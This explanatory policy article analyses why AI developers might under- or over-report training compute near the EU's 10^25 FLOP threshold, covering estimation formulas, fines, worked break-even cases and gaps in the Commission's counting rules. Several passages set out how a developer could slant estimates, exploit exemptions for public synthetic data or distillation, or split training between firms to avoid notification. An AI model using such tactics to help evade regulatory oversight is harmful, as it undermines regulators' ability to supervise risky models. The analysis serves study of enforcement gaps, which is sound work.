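# Incentives for AI developers to under-report or over-report training compute near regulatory thresholds

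## Training compute and the rules that depend on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments in the European Union and the United States have used it to decide which models bring extra legal duties for their developers, the organisations that train them. The duties apply above a set number of operations, called the threshold. Developers supply the figure themselves. They know how large their model is, how much data they used and how long their machines ran, while outsiders usually know these things only in part. A developer close to a threshold may therefore gain from under-reporting, while others may gain from over-reporting if customers or investors see a large training run as a sign of a strong model. The way developers calculate the figure partly determines who would misstate it and in which direction.

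### Two ways to estimate training compute

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measure an amount of work, but chip makers quote speed, in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to mix up. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 such chips running at full rated speed for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure that matters most in EU law.

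No developer counts the operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods of estimation, and developers may use either. The first starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6·P·D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Roughly one multiplication and one addition go into the model's prediction, and about four more operations go into working out how to correct the parameters. The formula suits large "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token.

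The example from here on is a hypothetical developer that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 10% below the EU threshold of 10^25, and training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would have reached the threshold. This figure covers only the main training run, but EU law also counts some of the work around that run, such as fine-tuning.

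The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N·L·H·U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak achieved in training. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the example developer ran 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 26.3 days at 40% utilisation, the product is again 9.0×10^24 FLOP, using the Commission's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for this chip.

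Raising utilisation by five percentage points, to 45%, with everything else unchanged brings the total to 1.01×10^25, just over the threshold. Utilisation is the part of the formula that an outsider is least able to check, because it comes from the developer's own measurements. The maker publishes the peak speed of its chips, and a company that rents out hardware will have some record of how many chips a customer used and for how long. The Commission had to assume a utilisation of 50% when it estimated one model's compute from the 370,000 chip-hours given in the model's public documentation.

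### What happens at each threshold

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The Act has no simple test for this, so the Commission added one in its guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. There are exceptions to the compute test. A model that only plays chess doesn't count as general-purpose even if its training took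 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model does count even if its training took less than 10^23.

The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself and carries heavier consequences. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as presenting systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and explain how the developer reached it. The developer may argue in the same filing that its model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web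 page that accompanies the longer document, developers submit these filings through a confidential platform. The public does not see the compute estimate unless the developer publishes it.

The Commission can still designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as presenting systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

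Rules in the United States have used a higher threshold, 10^26. It first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The example developer's training compute is less than a tenth of that, so only the EU threshold is relevant to it.

The 10^25 threshold probably still stands in December 2026, though the evidence for the last few months is indirect. The version of the European Commission's *General FAQ* online in April 2026 gave that figure. That month, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that tens of models were about to pass the threshold, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without amending the law. France and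 Germany had wanted it higher since at least the summer of 2025, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. In August 2026 the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still listed the threshold among the things the Commission may adapt, and did not mention any change to it.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, describes the amendments as a response to problems such as missing technical standards and the set-up of national authorities. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, is using the systemic-risk category. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk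 models received additional questions. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on evaluating such models. No known act changes the compute threshold. If the Commission raises it, the example developer will be well below it and larger developers will be close to it.

### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators wanted to identify the most capable models early, ideally before release. Capability tests require an existing model, but developers can estimate compute from their plans, because they have to reserve chips and budget for a large run well in advance. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate their total before the main training run begins, and to notify at that point if the estimate is above the threshold.

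Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that it rises with the cost of training, so a threshold spares small companies and universities. They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to get around, because a developer who uses less compute will generally end up with a weaker and less risky model.

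That last argument holds for the compute a developer uses, but not for the compute it reports. Training on less data makes the model worse, while reporting a smaller number harms the developer only if someone finds out. The stronger the link between compute and capability, the more a developer near the threshold would lose by cutting its training run, and the stronger its incentive to under-report instead.

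The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy. Some models use a great deal of compute for a narrow, harmless purpose such as predicting the weather, while others become dangerous with little. Training methods also improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found that, every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of the compute budget. At that pace, performance that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 10^24 FLOP two and a half years later. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

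Hooker (2024) doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold works well enough as a first filter to help regulators decide where to look, as long as a developer's duties depend on closer examination. The EU follows this approach only in part. Crossing its threshold triggers notification, but also the full set of systemic-risk duties, which continue while the Commission considers a developer's objections. A developer that believes its model is harmless may therefore see the threshold as arbitrary and feel little guilt about choosing the lower of two plausible compute estimates.

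### False reporting, slanted estimation, avoidance and silence

People who discuss "gaming" a compute threshold tend to conflate four kinds of behaviour that differ in legal status and in how easily anyone could detect them. To distinguish them, suppose the developer in the example had instead planned to train on 18 trillion tokens, which would take 1.08×10^25 FLOP and put the model over the EU threshold.

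**False reporting** means stating a figure the developer knows is wrong. The developer trains on all 18 trillion tokens but writes 15 trillion in its documentation and reports its compute as 9.0×10^24.

In **slanted estimation**, the developer invents no facts. It trains on 18 trillion tokens, estimates its compute from the hardware, and settles every debatable assumption in the way that lowers the total. The Commission allows any estimation method, provided that the result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a reported 9.0×10^24, that margin runs from 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25, which includes the true value of 1.08×10^25. Whether the developer has broken a rule then depends on what it believed. If its engineers thought 1.08×10^25 was more likely, 9.0×10^24 was not their best judgement, but proving that would require internal records.

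**Avoidance** means changing the training run and reporting its compute accurately. The developer stops at 15 trillion tokens and reports 9.0×10^24, the amount of compute it used. A regulator may regret the result, but the report contains no misstatement to correct.

**Silence** means failing to send a notification that the law requires. The developer uses 1.08×10^25 FLOP, knows it, and does not notify the Commission. The Commission can designate the model as presenting systemic risk and fine the developer for failing to notify.

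All four cases can look the same from outside, because a developer below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify and the Commission may at first receive no filing. If the developer has recorded the low figure, it is in the technical documentation, which must cover the computational resources used in training. The AI Office can ask to see this documentation, but would have no figure to question until it did.

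Overstatement is easier to spot because it is of little use unless people hear about it. A developer that used 9.0×10^24 FLOP might announce 1.2×10^25 to impress customers, either by inventing the number or by counting generously. From here on, under-reporting and over-reporting include both false reporting and slanted estimation. Avoidance and silence matter mainly as alternatives to them. A developer that can stay below the threshold without making its model much worse has no need to slant its figures, and one that expects nobody to ask for figures may not prepare any.

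## Which developers gain from a low figure, and when

A developer that has used more than 10^25 FLOP can report less and save the cost of the systemic-risk duties, but it risks a fine if the Commission finds out. The economist Gary Becker set out a way to analyse such choices in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the average loss from punishment. On this approach, under-reporting of training compute pays when

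B > p·(F + D)

A developer saves an amount B by staying below the threshold. If the Commission detects the false figure and punishes the developer for it, the developer pays a fine F and suffers other losses D, such as lost sales. The developer gains on average from a false figure if p, the chance of being detected and punished, is less than B/(F + D). A regulator that rarely catches anyone can therefore still deter offenders if the fines are large enough.

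The inequality leaves out avoidance, or reducing compute to stay below the threshold, which is legal and may be cheaper. The example developer that planned a run of 1.08×10^25 FLOP could do this by dropping about 1.4 trillion of its 18 trillion tokens (8%), which would make its model slightly worse. If that cost it €500,000 in sales, a false figure would be worth at most €500,000 more than avoidance, even if B were €5 million. A developer that planned to use 2×10^25 FLOP would have to halve its training run, which would harm the model much more. It would therefore have more to gain from a false figure, but it would also have to hide half of its compute.

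Timing also matters, because a developer can avoid crossing the threshold only before it has used the compute. Suppose the example developer finishes its main run at 9.0×10^24 and later adds 1.2×10^24 of fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, bringing the total to 1.02×10^25, just over the threshold. The European Commission expects developers to monitor compute throughout a model's life and to notify it if a model crosses the threshold after the main run. Unless the developer abandons the new version, it can only notify the Commission, misstate the figure or keep quiet.

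### What a developer saves by staying below the threshold

Most of B is the cost of complying with Article 55 of the AI Act. Developers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave, and must secure both the model and its physical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The European Commission says in its guidelines that developers must keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model exists, so part of B recurs. Developers can reuse some internal procedures for later models, so the first model over the threshold costs the most.

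There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of complying with Article 55 in its final form. The closest is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by a think tank that was arguing for strict rules while legislators were still negotiating the Act. It put the cost at 0.42% of total investment for a model at 10^25 FLOP, or about €1 million. About €480,000 would pay for four months of work by an internal evaluation team of five, €138,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

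That estimate may be too high or too low for the current law. The Future Society costed the European Parliament's draft, and most of the €360,000 was for a quality management system, which the final Article 55 does not require. Without that item, the total is about €620,000. But the memo included no costs for security, incident reporting or assessment after release. It also covered only work beyond what large developers were already doing, so a company with no safety team would pay more.

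The percentage looks small partly because the memo assumed that developers buy their chips, which brought total investment to €234 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the threshold at tens of millions of euros. €1 million is 2% of a €50 million budget.

Delay could cost a developer more than the compliance work. Developers must assess a model's risks, which takes time, although they do not need the Commission's approval before release. For a model expected to earn €60 million a year, each month of delay costs €5 million in revenue. A developer that already tests its models during training might lose no time, so B can differ widely between two companies with the same compute.

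Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may have more to lose than other developers by crossing the threshold. Below it, they can qualify for an open-source exemption from keeping technical documentation, informing companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The copyright and training-data duties still apply. A systemic-risk classification ends the exemption, so the developer takes on the duties it covered as well as those in Article 55.

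### Fines and other losses

According to the current text of the Act on the European Commission's web page *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include failing to notify and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a developer could be fined for a careless estimate even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone.

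Three percent of a turnover below €500 million is less than €15 million, so every developer of that size faces the same €15 million maximum. Small companies get a lower maximum for some other breaches of the Act, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that this relief applies only to fines under Article 99. In theory, a model developer with a turnover of €10 million could be fined one and a half times that amount.

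In practice the fine would probably be much lower. The Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate, and it also considers commitments the developer has made under a code of practice. The developer can respond to the preliminary findings before the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has also had little time to establish what a typical fine is. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties had applied for a year by then, but the Commission could not yet fine developers for breaking them, so F was zero during that year.

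D may be larger than the fine, because Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of €200 million and earns a quarter of it in the EU. Losing those sales for six months would reduce its revenue by €25 million, well above the maximum fine of €15 million. The Commission seems more likely to do this over a dangerous model than over a wrong number alone, but a developer that has skipped its risk assessment will find it harder to show that its model is safe.

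If a developer is caught and the Commission designates its model because it failed to notify, the systemic-risk duties are also backdated to the moment the model met the condition for classification, according to the European Commission. The developer cannot go back and carry out the missing assessments, so it has been in breach of Article 55 for the whole period, and it now has to pay for the work it hoped to avoid. For a developer that stayed below 10^25 and reported this truthfully, the duties start only when it learns that the Commission has designated its model because of its capabilities.

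The damage to a developer's reputation is harder to estimate. Companies that build products on a model rely on the developer's documentation, and a false compute figure would give them reason to doubt the rest of that documentation.

### Two worked cases

Assume for illustration that B is €5 million, which is about five times The Future Society's estimate and leaves some room for security costs and delay. Assume at first that D is zero.

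A developer with a turnover of €200 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, so it gains on average from a false figure if the chance of detection and punishment is below 5/15, or one in three. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion, so it gains on average only if that chance is below one in 300.

These results depend on the assumptions, and above all on the use of the maximum fine. The table changes one assumption at a time.

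| Assumption | Break-even chance, turnover of €200 million | Break-even chance, turnover of €50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| B of €5 million, maximum fine, no other losses | 33% | 0.33% |
| Fine of one-tenth of the maximum | over 100% | 3.3% |
| B of €1 million | 6.7% | 0.067% |
| Other losses of €5 million | 25% | 0.33% |

"Over 100%" means the smaller developer would gain even if it were certain to be caught, because a fine of €1.5 million is less than the €5 million saved. The Commission could prevent this by setting every fine above the developer's savings, but it would need a good estimate of B. For the larger developer, even a tenth of the maximum fine is €150 million, so B makes little difference.

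The row with other losses of €5 million roughly accounts for backdated duties, since a developer that gets caught still has to pay for compliance. Including them lowers the smaller developer's break-even chance from 33% to 25%.

### How the incentive differs between developers

The largest laboratories gain little from understating the compute of their flagship models. A laboratory that used 3×10^26 FLOP would have to hide about 97% of that compute to get below the EU threshold, and few people would believe the reported figure. Reporting 2×10^26 would be easier but would not remove any EU duty, because the same duties apply at every level above 10^25. The Commission could also designate such a model as posing systemic risk whatever its reported compute. These laboratories already have staff who test models, so avoiding the duties would save them less than it would save a newcomer.

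The same laboratory may have more reason to understate the training compute of a smaller model. Developers often sell cheaper models alongside the flagship, and one of these might have taken 1.1×10^25 FLOP. A believable understatement could bring it below the threshold, saving the laboratory a separate evaluation and perhaps some time before release. The fine, however, depends on the whole company's turnover. If the laboratory saves €620,000 and risks €1.5 billion, the expected fine exceeds the saving once the chance of being fined is above about 0.04%, or one in 2,400. A deliberate lie therefore makes little financial sense. A more likely problem is that a product team under time pressure picks a convenient estimate and nobody senior checks it.

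Mid-sized companies have the strongest incentive to under-report in this calculation. They are more likely to be near the threshold, they may have to build a safety team from nothing, and their maximum fine is small compared with that of a large laboratory. A start-up with little cash might be unable to pay a €15 million fine, and its owners would then lose only the company. However, the Commission's guidelines promise particular consideration for developers that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025 and that report difficulties in complying, which gives newcomers some reason to be honest.

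An open-weight developer's incentive to report a low figure depends largely on its licence. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. Licences that limit use to research or require large users to obtain separate permission do not qualify. The European Commission also excludes models available only through the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site, although the developer may sell optional support. Many companies that describe their models as open may not meet these conditions, and those that don't have no exemption to lose by reporting a high figure.

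Publishing the parameters also shrinks the part of B that comes from protecting them against theft, because a developer has little reason to spend money on that once anyone can download them. A recall is less of a threat too, because copies stay in circulation. But outsiders can count the parameters, which gives them one of the two numbers in the 6·P·D formula and makes a false figure riskier. An exempt developer doesn't have to keep the technical documentation in which the AI Office would normally find a compute figure, so an open-weight developer that wrongly places itself below the threshold may never have written one down for the regulator.

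Developers outside the EU face the same rules if they offer their models there. But they can stay out of the EU market, so a false low figure saves them no more than that market is worth to them. A developer with EU profits of €2 million before compliance costs of €5 million would do better to leave than to comply, so a false figure would save it only €2 million. According to *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, the Act could lead some companies to delay or withhold features in Europe, though mainly because of its rules on AI systems. If a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the European Commission holds that other company responsible for the model.

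The Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no assets in the EU, which gives such developers some protection. But a developer based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there. The amended text from Osborne Clarke requires the representative to check that the technical documentation exists and keep a copy for ten years. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A developer that files a false figure must therefore also deceive its representative or find one willing to take part.

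### Companies that modify another developer's model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can also become responsible for the modified version under the Act. The European Commission normally treats the company as the modified model's developer if the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications were that large, but that the number might grow. The one-third figure is only an indication, since the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

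This rule compares the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train the original, and the modifier controls only the first figure. Suppose the original model took 3×10^25 FLOP, so the limit is one-third of that, or 10^25. A company that uses 5×10^24 to modify it is well below the limit. If the original developer keeps its figure secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, the limit becomes one-third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3×10^24. The company is then over the limit and must take on the full systemic-risk duties. It could avoid them by understating its own compute or by assuming a high figure for the original.

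A modifier therefore benefits when the original developer publishes a high figure. If the developer reported 1.2×10^25 instead of the true 3×10^25, the limit would drop to 4×10^24. The modifier, who is the developer's customer, would then be over the limit and take on duties because of the false figure.

The rule also leaves room for avoidance. Suppose another company takes the example developer's model of 9.0×10^24 FLOP and adds 1.5×10^24. The modified model's training compute totals 1.05×10^25 FLOP, but the addition is only one-sixth of the original. On a plain reading of the guidelines, neither company has to notify. Work done on behalf of the original developer counts as its own, so hiring a contractor for the last part of the training would not help. Two companies with a looser relationship might be able to avoid notification by dividing the training.

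### How many models the threshold covers

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used data from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, two of them above 10^26. The total must be higher now, since tens more were reportedly about to pass the threshold in April 2026. Kumar and Manning's method gives a 90% chance that between 103 and 306 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median projection of 165.

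The projection starts from the total compute used for AI, which is assumed to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a detailed forecast of chip supply and spending, and 6.3-fold, from the training compute of past models, with three-quarters of the weight on the first. The projection then assigns 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models for public release. It divides that compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

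The projection does not show how many models the Act will cover, because it includes models that their developers never offer in the EU and leaves out modified versions of existing ones. It may also be too low. Epoch AI's list contains only models that meet some test of importance, such as high cost or wide use, and Kumar and Manning warn that it is less complete further from the frontier.

That gap matters for under-reporting. They expect only about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, so if the threshold stays at 10^25, much of the growth in the number of models above it will come from developers well behind the leaders. These smaller companies are the most likely to gain from a false figure, and the data on them are the weakest.

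The EU's code of practice for these models was written with a much smaller group in mind, with 5 to 15 developers expected to fall under its safety chapter at a time, according to the think tank interface. One developer can have many models, so both numbers could be right, but 165 models would probably come from more than 15 companies. Slaughter and May warn that the Commission could be inundated with models over the threshold. With the same staff, it would have less time to examine each model, and p would fall.

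### Where the calculation may go wrong

Under Becker's inequality, a company is indifferent between losing €5 million for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of losing €15 million. Few company lawyers would advise taking that chance, especially in a small company that a €15 million fine could bankrupt. Such caution lowers the break-even chance of a fine below 33%, perhaps by a lot. It may even lead some developers to notify when they are unsure whether they have crossed the threshold.

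A company that under-reports also needs its employees to keep quiet. The engineers who ran the training and the people who paid for the chips know roughly how much compute it took, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. If 30 employees know the true figure and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it while the model is on sale, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. The real odds are unknown, and employees influence one another, but the inequality understates the risk of a lie that depends on 30 people if p covers only what inspectors might find.

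B is smaller for developers that already do safety work. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous behaviour, to satisfy customers or for its own reasons, would avoid little more than paperwork by staying below the threshold. A developer below the threshold can also choose to follow the safety chapter of the code of practice, and one that does has almost no reason to lie about its compute.

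Other considerations make misreporting more likely than the inequality implies. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date benefits from a low figure, while the company pays any fine, perhaps after the manager has left. Some developers may also want to keep details of their models from the regulator, or to stay off the public list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must maintain. Both concerns are hard to express in euros, so estimates of compliance costs usually leave them out.

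Most of the reasons for caution apply more to reporting a false figure than to slanting an estimate. An engineer who would expose an invented number might accept a low but defensible assumption about utilisation, and a lawyer might approve it. The Commission would also find it harder to prove negligence if the reported figure was within its 30% margin. For a company just above the threshold, slanting the estimate could therefore save the same B as a false figure, with a much lower p.

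## How counting rules leave room for a lower figure

Two careful engineers can add up the training compute of the same model and get totals on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP. They may count different work, use different methods, or fill gaps in the records with different guesses. A regulator may therefore be unable to tell an honest low estimate from a slanted one. How much room developers have to report a lower figure depends mostly on the annex to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which covers what to count and how precise the total must be.

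### What developers should count

The AI Act describes only in general terms which compute counts. Recital 111, one of its explanatory passages, refers to computation for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the main training run), generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model) and fine-tuning. The Commission decided against a complete list because training methods are too varied and change too fast. As a general rule, it says developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

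The annex then gives examples of what to include and what developers may leave out. Some examples involve a second model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger parent model. A reward model scores another model's answers during training so that that model learns to give better ones.

| Work | Does it count? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes to capabilities |
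| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes | The developer needed all the samples to select the best ones |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | None given |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Need not | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | Need not | They only diagnose the model |
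| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Need not | They help only through what people learn from them |
| Training parent models for distillation | Need not | None given |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Need not | None given |
| Recomputing intermediate results during training | Need not | It only saves memory |

The annex's "need not" leaves the choice to the developer, so one company could include its reward models and another could leave them out, and both would comply.

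The total also depends on why it is calculated. The table applies when a developer checks whether its model presents systemic risk. For other purposes, such as checking whether a model has passed 10^23 FLOP, the level above which it normally counts as general-purpose, the Commission uses a narrower total that covers only computation directly contributing to parameter updates. A model can therefore have two correct figures, and an employee could mistakenly copy the lower one into a document that requires the higher one.

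The annex appears to be unchanged since July 2025. The European Commission said it would review the guidelines when experience or technology made this necessary, but its *General FAQ* still described the same rules in April 2026. A July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), mentions no new way of counting, but it is weak evidence because it gives two conflicting dates for the guidelines.

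The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation without an exception for public data, so the court could in principle require developers to count more compute than the Commission does.

### How synthetic data can decide the result

Suppose the example developer uses 9.0×10^24 FLOP for its main run, 0.8×10^24 for post-training (fine-tuning and other training after the main run), and 1.5×10^24 to generate synthetic data. The total is 1.13×10^25 FLOP if generating the synthetic data counts and 9.8×10^24 if it does not.

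The amount of synthetic data in this example is large but plausible. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 billion parameters could generate about 1.9 trillion tokens with 1.5×10^24 FLOP. If the developer kept one token in ten, about 190 billion would go into training. Under the Commission's rule, the developer must still count the computation for all 1.9 trillion. Counting only the computation for the tokens it kept would reduce the total to 9.95×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

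If the developer keeps the data private, it is over the threshold and has to notify the Commission, but if it publishes the data, it can leave out the 1.5×10^24 FLOP and stay below. The Commission's reason for this exception makes sense for a company that collects text from the internet and cannot tell which parts came from a model, but less sense for one that generated the data itself and knows how much compute that took. The annex sets no date by which the data must be public. Publishing it would help competitors, but for some developers that may cost less than complying with the systemic-risk duties.

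Experts who advised the Commission would have left out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, public or private. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes counting a doubtful computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. Generating synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models does neither, so the example model's total would be 9.8×10^24. The study compares such data to an ordinary dataset and argues that a company generating data in-house should not face a higher total than one that buys it. It acknowledges that recital 111 suggests this compute should count.

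The annex also has no rule for dividing compute when several models reuse the same data. A developer that trains ten models on the same private data could count the full 1.5×10^24 for each model or a tenth of it for each. Counting the full amount each time seems closer to the general rule, since all the data contributed to every model, but a developer that divided it by ten could argue that it stayed below the threshold.

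Discarded samples, whose compute counts, can also be hard to distinguish from failed experiments in generating data, whose compute need not be counted. A developer that generates data in ten batches and uses only the best one could describe the other nine as failed experiments. Whether that is fair depends on why the developer generated them, which may be hard to establish a year later.

### Techniques that the annex covers only in part

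Distillation leaves a larger gap. The annex lets the developer leave out the compute used to train the parent model, but does not mention the compute used to run it while the student learns. Suppose the example developer has a 500-billion-parameter parent model that processes all 15 trillion training tokens to produce outputs for the student to imitate. Running the parent takes 2 × 5×10^11 × 1.5×10^13, or 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the threshold, while the student's main run takes only 9.0×10^24 FLOP.

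This work seems to count under the general rule because it contributes to the student's capabilities, and Erben and colleagues would count it too. A developer might still read the exemption for parent models as covering everything those models do. Counting the work gives a total of 2.4×10^25 FLOP, while excluding it gives 9.0×10^24 FLOP, a much larger difference than any ordinary estimation error.

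Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well, raises a similar question. Generating the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so a count of parameter updates alone would have left out more than 99% of the computation. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models too. The Commission's general rule seems to include the computation used to generate attempts, although none of its examples mentions reinforcement learning.

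Developers can count the training compute of a merged model in three ways. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7×10^24 FLOP, uses another 2×10^24 FLOP on each of two specialised versions, and then averages their parameters to make a final model. Adding the full compute of both versions gives 1.8×10^25 FLOP, but this counts the base model twice. Counting it once, as Erben and colleagues recommend for merged models, gives 1.1×10^25. Using only the larger of the two versions' totals, which are equal here, gives 9×10^24.

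The study recommends this last method for a related technique, in which developers use existing models as the starting point for a larger one, but notes that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with several slightly smaller ones. The Commission counts the compute behind all the combined parameters for both techniques, which makes this harder.

The exemption for experiments covers a lot of computation. Denain and Wu's Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, lists experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models among the work that comes before a final run. It is reasonable to leave out most of the experiments, since a failed idea does not make the final model more capable. But because experiments use so much computation, counting even a small part of the final model's training as experimentation could take a developer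 below the threshold.

### Two methods, two answers

Engineers who agree on what to count may still get different results depending on whether they estimate compute from the model's design or from the hardware. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier research that found differences of up to a factor of two.

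Suppose one method gives the example developer 8.4×10^24 FLOP and the other gives 1.18×10^25 FLOP. The Commission allows either method, so the developer could calculate both and report the lower result. But because the rule depends on what the developer believes, calculating only one would be safer. The developer's records would then contain no second figure to explain, and it could honestly say that it knew of no higher estimate.

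The choice of formula can change the figure even within a single method. The simple 6·P·D formula leaves out part of the computation a model does on long texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report 3.8×10^25 FLOP with the simple formula, about 6% lower than the 4.06×10^25 they report with a more detailed calculation. Llama is so far above the 10^25 threshold that the difference doesn't affect its legal status, but the same proportional error would move a model from 1.05×10^25 to about 9.8×10^24, just below it.

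The hardware method uses a chip's peak speed, which depends on the precision of the numbers it handles. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed. A developer that measures utilisation against the faster speed but multiplies by the slower one will report half the true compute. This would be an error, because the Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision. In its consultation draft, the Commission told developers to average the peak speeds if they used the same chips with different number formats, but the final annex mentions averaging only for different types of hardware.

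### The 30% margin

Under the Commission's 30% margin, a developer that reports a figure R must judge that the true figure, T, satisfies

0.7·R ≤ T ≤ 1.3·R

With a 30% margin, a reported figure of 9.9×10^24 is compatible with a true value of up to about 1.29×10^25. The lowest figure a developer could report and still be within the margin of the 10^25 threshold is about 7.7×10^24, since 1.3 times that is just over 10^25. If a developer reports less than this and the true value is above the threshold, the error is larger than the margin.

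The margin is lopsided because the Commission measures it against the reported figure. A report can be up to 23% below the true value or 43% above it. If the true value is 1.13×10^25, the example developer could report anything from 8.7×10^24 to 1.6×10^25 and stay within the margin.

The margin limits how wrong an honest estimate may be, and does not entitle the developer to take 23% off. If its engineers believe the total is 1.13×10^25, it should report 1.1×10^25 after rounding.

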